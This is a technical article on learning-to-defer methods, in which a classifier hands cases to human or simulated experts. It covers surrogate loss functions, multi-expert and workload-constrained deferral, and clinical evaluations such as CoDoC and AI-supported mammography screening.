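In the 1,000-case example, the model was right on 95% of the 500 easiest cases, 70% of the 300 in the middle and 40% of the 200 hardest. Suppose an expert is right on 90%, 60% and 80% of the cases in those groups. The expert is more accurate than the model only on the hardest group, so the model should defer only those cases.

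| Who decides | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 23.5% | 765 |
| Expert alone | 0% | none | 790 |
| Expert takes every case below 75% confidence | 50% | 5.0% | 815 |
| Expert takes the hardest group | 80% | 14.4% | **845** |

Selective risk is misleading here. Handing the middle group to the expert as well lowers it from 14.4% to 5%, but the system makes 30 more errors because the expert is less accurate than the model on those cases. A designer who knew only the expert's overall accuracy, 79%, might use that as the confidence threshold and mistakenly hand over the middle group.

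An expert's time also costs something. If a consultation costs c times as much as an error, the model should defer only when the expert's advantage is at least c. On the hardest group that advantage is 40 percentage points, so deferring is worthwhile there if a consultation costs at most 0.4 times as much as an error.

### A "defer" category

Like Cortes and colleagues' loss for abstention, the system loss has no useful gradient for training, so developers minimise a surrogate loss instead. The surrogate should be consistent, or Bayes-consistent, which means that with unlimited data, any function that minimises it among all possible functions also minimises the system loss. Cortes and colleagues had consistent surrogates for two categories, but Ni and colleagues showed in 2019 that the same construction cannot be consistent for more than two.

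Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent surrogate for any number of categories by treating deferral as one more category. A network for K categories gets K + 1 outputs, which a softmax turns into q₁ to q_K and q_defer. The network answers with its top category unless q_defer is at least as large, in which case it defers. The loss on one training case is

−log q_y − 1[m = y] · log q_defer.

If the expert got the case wrong, the second term is zero, leaving the ordinary classification loss. If the expert got it right, training raises the model's scores for both the correct category and "defer". The training data must therefore include the expert's answer to each case as well as the correct one.

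Averaged over all cases that look like x, the loss is

−Σₖ P(y = k | x) · log qₖ − P(m = y | x) · log q_defer.

The weights on the logarithms add up to 1 + P(m = y | x). A weighted sum of this kind is lowest when each output is proportional to its weight, so the minimiser is

qₖ = P(y = k | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)) and q_defer = P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)).

Both outputs have the same denominator, so the larger one corresponds to the model or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right. In the middle group, the model is right with probability 0.7 and the expert with probability 0.6, so the outputs are 0.7/1.6 = 0.4375 and 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, and the model answers.

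| Group | Model right | Expert right | Top category's output | "Defer" output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 500 | 95% | 90% | 0.500 | 0.474 | Answer |
| Middle 300 | 70% | 60% | 0.4375 | 0.375 | Answer |
| Hardest 200 | 40% | 80% | 0.222 | 0.444 | Defer |

### Why the earlier loss never deferred

Madras and colleagues had trained their two-stage system with a mixture-of-experts loss, which weights the losses of model and expert by the probability of using each. In Mozannar and Sontag's version for many categories, s is the probability of deferring, p_y is the classifier's softmax output for the correct category, and the loss is

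(1 − s) · (−log p_y) + s · 1[m ≠ y].

The mixture loss combines an error count for the expert with a log loss for the model, and the two are in different units. Suppose there are two categories, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The lowest average log loss the model can reach is 0.61, while an expert who is right 60% of the time has an average loss of 0.4. The mixture loss is therefore lowest when the system defers, even though the model errs on only 30% of such cases and the expert on 40%.

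In practice, the mismatch had the opposite effect when Mozannar and Sontag tried the mixture loss on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. A large network can memorise its training images, which drives its log loss on them towards zero. The expert's loss did not fall, so letting the model answer always gave a lower training loss than deferring, and the system learned never to defer.

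### A classifier that leaves room for the expert

In 2019, Raghu and colleagues proposed a more obvious approach. They train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and hand a case to the expert when the expert's estimated chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. With perfect estimates this is the best rule, so the approach is also consistent. It is weaker when the classifier is too simple to get everything right.

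Suppose a classifier reads one measurement between 0 and 10 and can use only a single cut-off. The cases are spread evenly. The correct answer is A below 3, B between 3 and 5, and A again above 5. The expert always answers A. Trained on its own, the classifier does best by answering A everywhere, which is wrong on 20% of cases. No rejector can then help, because the classifier and the expert make the same mistakes. A classifier that answers A below 3 and B above 3 is wrong on half of all cases by itself, but the system makes no errors if it defers every case above 5 to the expert.

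Mozannar and Sontag tested a similar situation on artificial data with two groups, one of which the expert classified as well as possible. The classifier could draw only a flat boundary. Over 200 random trials, the best version of their loss beat the confidence method by an average of 6.4 percentage points. That version dropped the −log q_y term whenever the expert was right, which let the classifier ignore those cases but made the loss inconsistent. The consistent loss only matched the confidence method, because it still penalised the classifier for missing the correct category on cases the expert could handle.

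On CIFAR-10, where the network was flexible, the new loss had a smaller advantage over the confidence method, about 1 percentage point on average. The advantage was larger when training data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten categories, system accuracy was 70.1% with the new loss and 62.3% with the confidence method. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this larger gap to training one network rather than two.

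### The test with simulated human annotators

CIFAR-10H adds about fifty crowdworkers' answers to each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator by drawing one answer at random from those given for each image. This annotator was right 95.2% of the time, ranging from 91.0% on cats to 97.8% on horses. Mozannar and Sontag used half of the images to train a model to predict when the annotator would err, and kept the other half for testing. They then used that model to fill in the missing expert labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

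| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on cases the model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator alone | 95.2% | 0% | none |
| Confidence method | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |
| "Defer" category, deferral learned last | 96.0% | 61% | 98.1% |
| "Defer" category, expert labels filled in | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |

Per 10,000 images, the annotator alone makes about 480 errors. The best system makes about 370 and consults the annotator on slightly less than half of the images. The confidence method makes about as many errors as the annotator alone but consults the annotator on only a fifth of the images. Compared with the confidence method, the best system avoids about 120 errors but needs about 2,780 more consultations, or 23 for each error avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of an annotator, which the loss in this test did not include.

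The annotator was also a random draw from a crowd, so could not tire or react to being sent only hard cases. On a hate speech task with simulated experts, the two methods performed almost equally, scoring 92.9% and 92.4% with one of the experts.

### Reading the expert's accuracy from the network

The minimiser of the "defer" loss also contains an estimate of how often the expert is right. Rearranging its formula gives

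P(m = y | x) = q_defer / (1 − q_defer).

In the middle group this is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, as it should be. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, noticed that a real network's estimate can exceed 1. At the minimum of the loss, q_defer never exceeds one half, but a softmax output can be anything between 0 and 1, and an output of 0.6 gives an estimate that the expert is right 150% of the time. In a CIFAR-10 test with an expert who was right on 75% of images in five categories and 20% in the others, the estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

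An impossible estimate, such as a probability above 1, can still lead to the right decision, because deciding whether to defer only requires comparing the expert with the model. Accuracy matters more when the expert charges a fee, since the designer then needs to know how much better the expert is. It also matters for judging how risky a deferred case remains. Rounding every estimate above 1 down to 1 doesn't solve this, because it treats all those cases as risk-free.

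Verma and Nalisnick replace the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image shows a cat, whether it shows a dog and, last, whether the expert will be right. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), turns each score g into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. In this one-versus-all loss, the question about the expert contributes log(1 + e⁻ᵍ) if the expert was right and log(1 + eᵍ) if not, and the questions about categories work the same way. The minimiser gives the probabilities directly, 0.7 and 0.6 in the middle group, so this loss is consistent too.

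In the same CIFAR-10 test, the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy was 3.0 percentage points with one-versus-all and 7.6 with the softmax, after capping the softmax estimates at 1. The system's accuracy with one-versus-all was as good or slightly better. But its category probabilities no longer have to sum to 1, so only the highest is meaningful as a confidence score.

### Guarantees for simple models

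Consistency assumes a search over all possible functions, but developers search a restricted family, such as linear models or networks of a certain size. The guarantee may then be of little use, as the classifier with a single cut-off shows. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) therefore call for realizable consistency, which means that if some classifier and rejector in the family make no errors together, minimising the surrogate within that family must find such a pair. Neither the softmax loss with a "defer" category nor the one-versus-all loss has this property.

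They propose a small change to the "defer" loss:

−2 · log(q_y + 1[m = y] · q_defer).

When the expert is right, the new loss depends only on the sum of q_y and q_defer, so the network can put all its weight on either. For example, if q_defer is 0.90 and q_y is 0.05, the 2020 loss is −log 0.05 − log 0.90 = 3.10. Nearly all of that comes from the low q_y, even though the expert will supply the correct category. The new loss is −2 · log 0.95 = 0.10.

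In the single cut-off example, the scores 0 for A, x − 3 for B and 2x − 8 for "defer" give the error-free division. Multiplying all three by larger and larger numbers makes the network more certain of these choices, and the new loss falls towards zero. The 2020 loss grows without limit, because q_A shrinks towards zero on every case above 5, where A is correct. Training with the 2020 loss would therefore move the network away from the error-free division.

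The new loss is harder to minimise because it can have several separate low points. Some difficulty is unavoidable, because Mozannar and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a linear classifier and linear rejector that together do noticeably better than a coin toss, even when a perfect such pair exists. The proof assumes that the problem classes NP and RP differ, as most computer scientists believe. It uses an expert who always answers 0, so the system can answer 1 only when the rejector keeps the case and the classifier outputs 1. These cases form the overlap of two half-spaces, and learning such an overlap from examples was already known to be hard.

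They also give an exact method for small problems. Let tᵢ be 1 if the classifier is wrong on case i, and rᵢ be 1 if the system defers it. The classifier's contribution to the loss is (1 − rᵢ) · tᵢ, a product that standard optimisation software handles badly. Since both numbers are 0 or 1, the product equals max(0, tᵢ − rᵢ), which linear constraints can express. The software can then search for the classifier and deferral rule that together make the fewest training errors.

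On artificial data with a perfect linear solution, the exact method and the new loss both came close to zero error, and every earlier method failed. With some noise and 1,000 training cases, the best possible error was 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the 2020 loss 21.4%, so the new loss closed only about a quarter of the gap between the 2020 loss and the best possible error.

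A classifier trained this way may perform very poorly on the cases it would defer, which is a problem if the expert is unavailable. Mozannar and colleagues' method can counter this by mixing in some of the ordinary classification loss, but the guarantee no longer applies to the combined loss.

They could not determine whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, as part of a wider family:

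c · Ψ(q_y) + (1 − c) · Ψ(q_y + q_defer).

Here c is the penalty for deferring the case, and Ψ is a decreasing function. If c is 1 when the expert errs and 0 otherwise, Ψ(t) = −log t gives half the 2023 loss. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, both guarantees also hold for other penalties, including a fee for the expert's time.

With these losses, the expert's accuracy can no longer be read directly from the model's outputs. Suppose a case has two possible categories, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the expert is right 60% of the time whichever is correct. The outputs that minimise the 2023 loss are 61% and 22% for the categories and 17% for "defer". The model rightly answers instead of deferring, but the 17% doesn't directly measure the expert's 60% accuracy.

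On real tasks, the choice of loss made little difference to accuracy. Mao and colleagues tested the losses on CIFAR-10H, on tweets that may contain hate speech, and on predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend. On the last task, system accuracy was between 66.0% and 66.8% for every loss. The table gives the results for the other two tasks.

| Loss | Hate speech: accuracy | Coverage | CIFAR-10H: accuracy | Coverage |
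|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with "defer" (2020) | 91.6% | 45% | 96.3% | 64% |
| One-versus-all (2022) | 92.2% | 59% | 96.3% | 68% |
| Sum inside the logarithm (2023) | 91.8% | 55% | 96.6% | 67% |
| Ψ(t) = (1 − t^0.7)/0.7 (2024) | 92.2% | 58% | 96.8% | 77% |
| Ψ(t) = 1 − t (2024) | 92.0% | 53% | 96.6% | 77% |

Most of the accuracy differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. But the coverage column shows that on CIFAR-10H, models trained with the 2024 losses sent the annotator 23% of the images instead of 36%, with no drop in accuracy.

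### Keeping the model fixed

All these losses train the classifier and rejector together, in one stage. In two-stage training, the developer takes a finished model and trains only a router, which sends each case either to the model or to an expert. The model counts as one more expert with its own error rate. This suits a model that is too expensive to retrain, but the model can't then learn to specialise in the cases the expert finds hard. In the single cut-off example, the result would stay at 80% with two-stage training.

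Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study both set-ups. With one model and one expert, the router has scores r₁ and r₂ and picks the higher. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of using each on a given case, one suitable loss is

c₁ · log(1 + e^(r₁ − r₂)) + c₂ · log(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

If only the model errs, c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0, and training raises r₂ relative to r₁. If both are right, the loss is zero and the case has no effect on the router. The gap r₁ − r₂ that minimizes the average loss over similar cases is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's error rate to the model's. If the expert errs 40% of the time and the model 30%, the gap is log(4/3) = 0.29, so the router picks the model. This loss is consistent in both senses.

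Mao and colleagues prove the same for a generalised loss with three or more experts, but their proof assumes that at most one expert is right on any case. This assumption, which they call natural, excludes most groups of competent people, because three experts whose accuracies add up to more than 100% must sometimes be right on the same case.

In the two-stage tests, the simulated experts were accurate on different categories. The new loss raised system accuracy over a 2023 version from 92.9% to 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.0% to 68.7% on CIFAR-100. Models trained with the one-stage loss for several experts showed similar gains but deferred much more often. On photographs of house numbers, the model answered 65% or 79% of cases itself under two earlier losses but only 27% under the new one, and accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points. Training did not discourage these deferrals, because it included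 no penalty for consulting an expert.

### Several experts at once

The "defer" loss extends to J experts by giving each one an output and adding a −log term for every expert who is right. The outputs that minimise the loss then all have the same denominator, which is 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose a model is right with probability 95% and each of ten interchangeable experts is right with probability 90%. The denominator is 10, so the model's output is 0.095 and each expert's is 0.090. With a single expert, the outputs were 0.500 and 0.474. The order is still correct with ten experts, but the difference the network has to learn falls from 0.026 to 0.005.

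In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show that extra experts also distort training. With ten experts, a case they all get right adds eleven terms to the loss, while a case they all get wrong adds one. Easy cases therefore count far more than hard ones, where the model's own answer matters most.

PiCCE, another loss from 2026, avoids this by rewarding only the highest-scoring expert among those who are right, which pushes down the scores of the others who are right. An expert who scores slightly higher early in training keeps being rewarded, and a specialist who is valuable on a few unusual cases may never be given any of them. In an artificial test, PiCCE never chose the specialist when a rival was also right, while Montreuil and colleagues' loss chose the specialist in 99.4% of those cases.

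The one-stage loss for several experts that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2025 has a different weakness. When deferring is penalized only for the expert's errors, the loss simplifies to 1 minus the total output on all choices that would be right. The loss doesn't depend on how that total is divided, so a network that relies on the experts gets little training signal to learn the categories itself.

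Montreuil and colleagues separate the two jobs. One softmax covers only the categories, giving p₁ to p_K, and each expert j has a separate sigmoid output uⱼ for the probability of being right. With tⱼ = 1 if expert j was right and 0 if not, the loss is

−log p_y − (w/J) · Σⱼ [tⱼ · log uⱼ + (1 − tⱼ) · log(1 − uⱼ)],

where w sets how much the experts count overall. The system answers if the top category's probability is at least as high as every uⱼ, and otherwise defers to the expert with the highest. One expert's answers don't affect the score of another, and copying an expert leaves the balance between the two parts unchanged.

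They compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped heavily, and on CIFAR-10H with several human answers per image. These are the system accuracies:

| Loss | 8 simulated experts | 32 simulated experts | 5 human answers | 20 human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
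| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Softmax with "defer" | 81.5% | 71.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| One minus the total | 70.3% | 70.3% | 94.8% | 94.6% |

With the simulated experts, every method except the new one did worse than a classifier that never defers, and the 2020 loss did another 10 points worse as the pool grew from 8 to 32 experts. With human answers, the ranking was similar but the differences were small. Deferring with any of these methods removed at least half of the classifier's errors, and replacing the 2020 loss with the new one removed about 60 more per 10,000 images. The simulated pools were designed to expose the older losses' faults, so the human results probably better indicate what a developer would gain.

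The new loss resembles the confidence method that Mozannar and Sontag tried to improve on. If the two parts use separate networks, it amounts to training an ordinary classifier and a separate predictor of each expert's success. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points between training the two parts together and training them one after the other. Sharing a network between them added about 0.4 points. The classifier's part of the loss doesn't depend on the experts, so it doesn't directly push the classifier to specialise, and in the single cut-off example this method would also stay at 80%. This matters little for a flexible network with plenty of data, but the argument for the 2023 loss is stronger when a small model is paired with a strong expert.

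Even with good estimates, deferring can lower accuracy. On a task of identifying forest types, with five other models as experts, the classifier trained with the new loss was right 94.1% of the time by itself, but the whole system only 93.4%. On the deferred cases, the classifier must have been more accurate than the experts that received them. A developer should compare the system with its own classifier as well as with one trained separately, which here was right only 92.9% of the time.

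### Choosing what the expert sees

An expert's accuracy also depends on the information that comes with the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both an expert and a source of advice, such as a search result or a customer's payment history, before it sees the advice. Each expert and each source may have a fee. For each expert, the best rule finds the advice option with the lowest sum of expected error and advice fee. It then adds each expert's own fee and picks the expert with the lowest total.

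Suppose a system can send a case to expert A or expert B, with or without a laboratory report. A is right on 80% of such cases without the report and 85% with it, while B is right on 75% without it and 95% with it. The experts charge equal fees, and the report's price is counted as 0.05 of an error. Leaving out the equal fees, A's expected loss is 0.20 either way, and B's is 0.25 without the report and 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 with it. The system should therefore send the case to B with the report, although A is the better expert without it.

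Training one score for the choice of expert and another for the choice of advice, and multiplying their losses, can lead to the wrong choice of expert. In the paper's example, one expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a cost of 0.20 either way. The first is the better choice because the advice is optional. With exponential losses, however, the router compares 2√(cost without advice × cost with advice), which is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. It therefore prefers the second expert, because the first has a high cost with advice that the system would never use.

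Scoring every pair of expert and source as a separate option avoids this error, but training then requires data on how each pair performs. Buying every source for every training case may cost too much. If the developer buys one of four sources at random for each case, the usual correction counts each observed result four times. The estimate of a pair's performance then varies with how often its source was chosen, even if the pair's error rate never changes.

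Montreuil and colleagues reduce this noise with a reference expert who works without advice and whose accuracy is known on every training case. The network learns the reference's error rate and two error rates for each pair, one for cases the reference gets right and one for cases it gets wrong. If the reference errs on 20% of cases, and a pair errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the pair's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. All cases, including those without the relevant source, improve the estimate of the reference's error rate. In a simulation with a one-in-four chance of obtaining a source, this method cut the variance of the pair's estimated error rate by 47.5% compared with averaging only the cases where the source was obtained.

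The gains on real data were small. In a fact-checking task, three language models served as experts and the sources were passages retrieved from a text collection. At one level of fees, the average error plus fees was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for scoring every pair separately. On card fraud, the figures were 0.253 and 0.258. With a limit of 8,000 purchased sources for the fraud task, buying fewer sources per case for more training cases gave 0.256, and buying all four for fewer cases gave 0.263. All these results come from development data, which the paper also used to choose the reference expert and some training settings, so differences this small may not appear on new cases.

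## Deferring to real people

Most of the experts in these tests were programs or stored labels, which had an answer for every case. A human expert, such as a doctor or a fraud analyst, has answered only some of the past cases, can take a limited number of new ones, and may decide differently when told a model has deferred the case to them.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) argues that these differences make learning to defer impractical for many real teams. Its example is a company that checks online purchases for fraud. A model screens thousands of purchases a day, and analysts review a small share, such as the 5% on which the model is least confident.

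### Collecting the expert's answers

Training with a "defer" loss requires the expert's answer to every training case, but the fraud team has expert answers for only 5% of its purchases. In their CIFAR-10H test, Mozannar and Sontag predicted the annotator's missing answers from the available ones. Leitão and colleagues object that such predictions are reliable only if the labelled cases resemble the unlabelled ones. The analysts' cases differ from the rest because the existing system selects hard cases for review.

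Suppose analysts review the 50 hardest of every 1,000 purchases and are right on 70% of them. They would be right on 98% of the other 950, but they never see those. A predictor of the analysts' accuracy trained on the reviewed purchases will probably estimate about 70% for every purchase. If the model is 90% sure about one of the easier purchases, the system will let the model decide, although an analyst would be more likely to be right. Since no analyst reviews such purchases, no new data will correct the mistake.

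One remedy is to also send the analysts a random sample of the easier purchases. At a rate of 2%, this adds 19 reviews per 1,000 purchases. Those 19 represent 950 purchases, so each must count 50 times as much as a review of a hard purchase. The unweighted average over all 69 reviews would be about 78%, while the weighted average would be 96.6%, which is the analysts' true accuracy over all 1,000 purchases.

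Other methods try to learn more from the answers experts have already given. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) summarises a 2025 method by Nguyen and colleagues that fills in missing answers through expectation-maximisation. The method estimates how likely each possible answer is, retrains on those estimates and repeats. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses pools of experts who have each supplied only a few answers. Neither approach can replace evidence about a kind of case that no expert has reviewed.

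The correct answer may be missing too. If an analyst blocks a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent, so blocking a legitimate purchase never shows up as a mistake. This is known as the selective labels problem. One can still compare analysts by the fraud they let through, provided they block equally often. Suppose analysts A and B each receive 1,000 purchases at random and block 100. If 9 of the purchases A allowed turn out to be fraudulent, compared with 18 of those B allowed, A is probably more accurate.

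### Experts with different strengths

Analysts may specialise in different types of fraud, which an average for the whole team doesn't show. But measuring each analyst on the same cases takes much more of the team's time. If all five members of a team review every purchase, the team gets through a fifth as many as it would with one reviewer per purchase.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* avoids this problem by not training a rejector. Its method uses each expert's past answers to work out which categories that expert tends to confuse, and the experts need not have answered the same cases. For each new case, a conformal predictor lists the plausible categories so that the list contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the list has only one category, the model answers. Otherwise, the system picks the expert best suited to the case.

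For example, the list might contain pneumonia and heart failure. Doctor A is right on 85% of all cases but mixes up these two conditions 30% of the time. Doctor B is right on 80% of all cases but mixes them up only 10% of the time, so the case should go to B. A weakness of the method is that the model answers whenever only one category remains on the list, even if an expert would be more accurate. The experts' records must also come from cases like the new ones, so a record of only hard cases would again be misleading.

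Some decisions need more than one person. In the thesis summary *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil (2026) describes cancer treatment, which may require a radiologist, a pathologist and an oncologist. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) uses conformal methods to choose a group of experts for each case. Montreuil lists handling experts who join and leave the pool as a problem still under study.

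### When staff cannot take every case

The deferral rule treats each case separately, so it may select more cases than the staff can handle. Suppose it selects 300 and the staff can take 100. The 300 cases fall into three groups of 100:

| Group | Model right | Expert right | Extra correct decisions if deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | 40% | 45% | 5 |
| Rare conditions | 55% | 85% | 30 |
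| Routine but subtle cases | 70% | 80% | 10 |

If the model decides all 300 cases, it gets 165 right. Sending the staff the 100 cases with the lowest model confidence, which are the blurred images, raises the number of correct decisions to 170. Sending them the rare conditions instead raises it to 195. Cases are therefore best ranked for deferral by expected gain, which is the staff's chance of being right minus the model's. Deferring all 300 would bring 45 extra correct decisions, and this ranking brings 30 of them while giving the staff a third of the work.

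A workload limit has the same effect as a fee for each consultation. Any fee worth between 0.10 and 0.30 of an error would produce the same list of 100 cases. If the staff can take 200 cases the next day, the system lowers the cut-off and adds the routine but subtle ones. *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions* (Ponomarev, 2026) trains a model to rank cases this way, so a manager can change the coverage without retraining the rejector. It outperformed earlier methods on CIFAR-10H.

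The developer can rank a day's cases only after they have all arrived. If each case needs an immediate decision, the developer has to set the cut-off from past days. When 1,000 independent cases arrive each day and staff can review 100, a cut-off that selects 10% on average will select too many on almost half of all days. Lowering the average to 8% reduces this to about one day in a hundred, but leaves a fifth of the staff's time unused on an average day.

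Deferral is harder when each person can take only a limited number of cases. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one of two cases. Ana would be right with probability 95% on the first and 90% on the second, and Ben with probability 90% and 60%. Although Ana is better at both, she should take the second case, where Ben is more likely to be wrong. That assignment produces 1.80 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.55 for the reverse. Leitão and colleagues similarly argue that a team's best analyst should get the cases on which the others are most likely to fail, whereas the methods they reviewed would send that analyst everything. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses this problem and also allows for some errors being more costly than others.

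### When the rejector is unsure

Ranking cases by estimated gain tends to put overestimates at the top, especially if the estimates come from few expert answers. For example, a case with an estimated gain of 10 percentage points and a plausible range from −5 to 25 may not be worth deferring, while one with an estimated gain of 8 points and a range from 4 to 12 almost certainly is.

In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) have the rejector report this uncertainty by returning a set of verdicts or an interval for the gain, rather than a single verdict. If the set contains both "defer" and "answer", or the interval includes zero, the data does not show whether the model or the person is more likely to be right. The system can then take extra care, for instance by withholding the automatic answer and asking two people. Fang and Nalisnick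 tried two forms of selective prediction based on this uncertainty, on tasks from image classification to hate speech, and found that decisions became safer.

A deferral system can also save experts' time by accounting for uncertainty about the diagnosis itself. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, tested this on a system that looks for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of sick patients the system finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are right. The system scored 0.96 both with and without the uncertainty information, but with it the system deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%.

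### Tests on past clinical decisions

Leitão and colleagues also object to training the classifier and rejector together, because a classifier that has specialised in the cases it keeps can't advise analysts on the ones it hands over. Two-stage training avoids this by leaving the classifier unchanged. Leaving it unchanged may be the only option in medicine, because regulations or the manufacturer's rights can prevent a hospital from altering a diagnostic model.

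CoDoC, a system from researchers at Google and DeepMind, works with any such locked model. It uses only the model's confidence score and a set of past cases with the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in the preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), whose final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

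The aim is to improve sensitivity, the share of sick people whom the system identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears. Take a range of scores for which the model's answer is "no cancer". Let u be the share of all cancer patients who have such a score and whom the clinician would catch, and v the share of all healthy women who have such a score and whom the clinician would wrongly recall. Deferring these cases raises sensitivity by u and lowers specificity by v. If sensitivity has weight w and specificity has weight 1 − w, deferring is worthwhile when

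w · u > (1 − w) · v.

With u = 2%, v = 0.3% and equal weights, the system should defer. When the model answers "cancer", deferring instead removes false alarms but risks missing cancers. Small sets of past cases contain few cancers, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing helped when CoDoC had fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from, and made almost no difference with large sets.

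Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used a simpler rule with two cut-offs. The model classifies a mammogram as normal if its score is below the lower cut-off and as suspicious if it is above the upper one. A radiologist decides the cases in between. Leibig and colleagues call this approach "decision referral". The table gives sensitivity followed by specificity.

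| Test | Clinicians alone | Model alone | With deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC, UK, deferring to double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| CoDoC, US, deferring to one radiologist | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Decision referral, two new German sites | 87.2%, 93.4% | 84.6%, 91.3% | 89.8%, 94.3% |

In all three tests, the model was less accurate than the clinicians it was helping, but the two together did at least as well as either alone on both measures. In the UK, where two radiologists normally read each scan and a third may settle disagreements, CoDoC reduced the number of readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The share of healthy women who got false alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, or by about a fifth, though the abstract's figure is 25%. At the German sites, the model correctly classified 63% of scans as normal without a radiologist.

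The sensitivities in different rows aren't comparable. The UK figures count cancers confirmed within 39 months of the scan, while the German ones count only cancers that screening found at the time, so they leave out cancers that both radiologists missed. The American test set contained only about 30 women with cancer, and a sensitivity of 96.7% there means 29 out of 30.

Deferral did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using scans from almost 24,000 people in Dhaka. Specificity improved by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems, but did not improve significantly for the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule would have helped those two, they let CoDoC defer cases in up to ten separate ranges of confidence scores and tuned it directly on the test data. The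 improvement was still close to zero, so no rule based on the confidence score alone could have done much better with those two models. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

Both mammography studies are retrospective. They reused opinions that clinicians had given without the deferral system, and assumed they would have given the same opinions with it. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, including the wrong ones. Both papers call for prospective studies, which follow patients while clinicians use the system.

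### Deferral in working screening programmes

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) later studied decision referral in daily use in Germany, following 461,818 women at 12 sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists still read every scan. The software tagged some scans as normal, and it displayed a warning if a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the model had given it a very high score for suspicion.

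After statistical adjustment, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and they used it more often on scans that the model classified as normal, so the result depends on how well the adjustment corrected for this.

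The radiologists did not behave as assumed in the simulation. They saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers on scans that the model had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. This calculation is the best available estimate of what the model could do alone.

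The strongest evidence on AI-supported screening comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared standard double reading with a system in which the model's risk score determined how many radiologists read each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate score, and two read high-risk scans. The model also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

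| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

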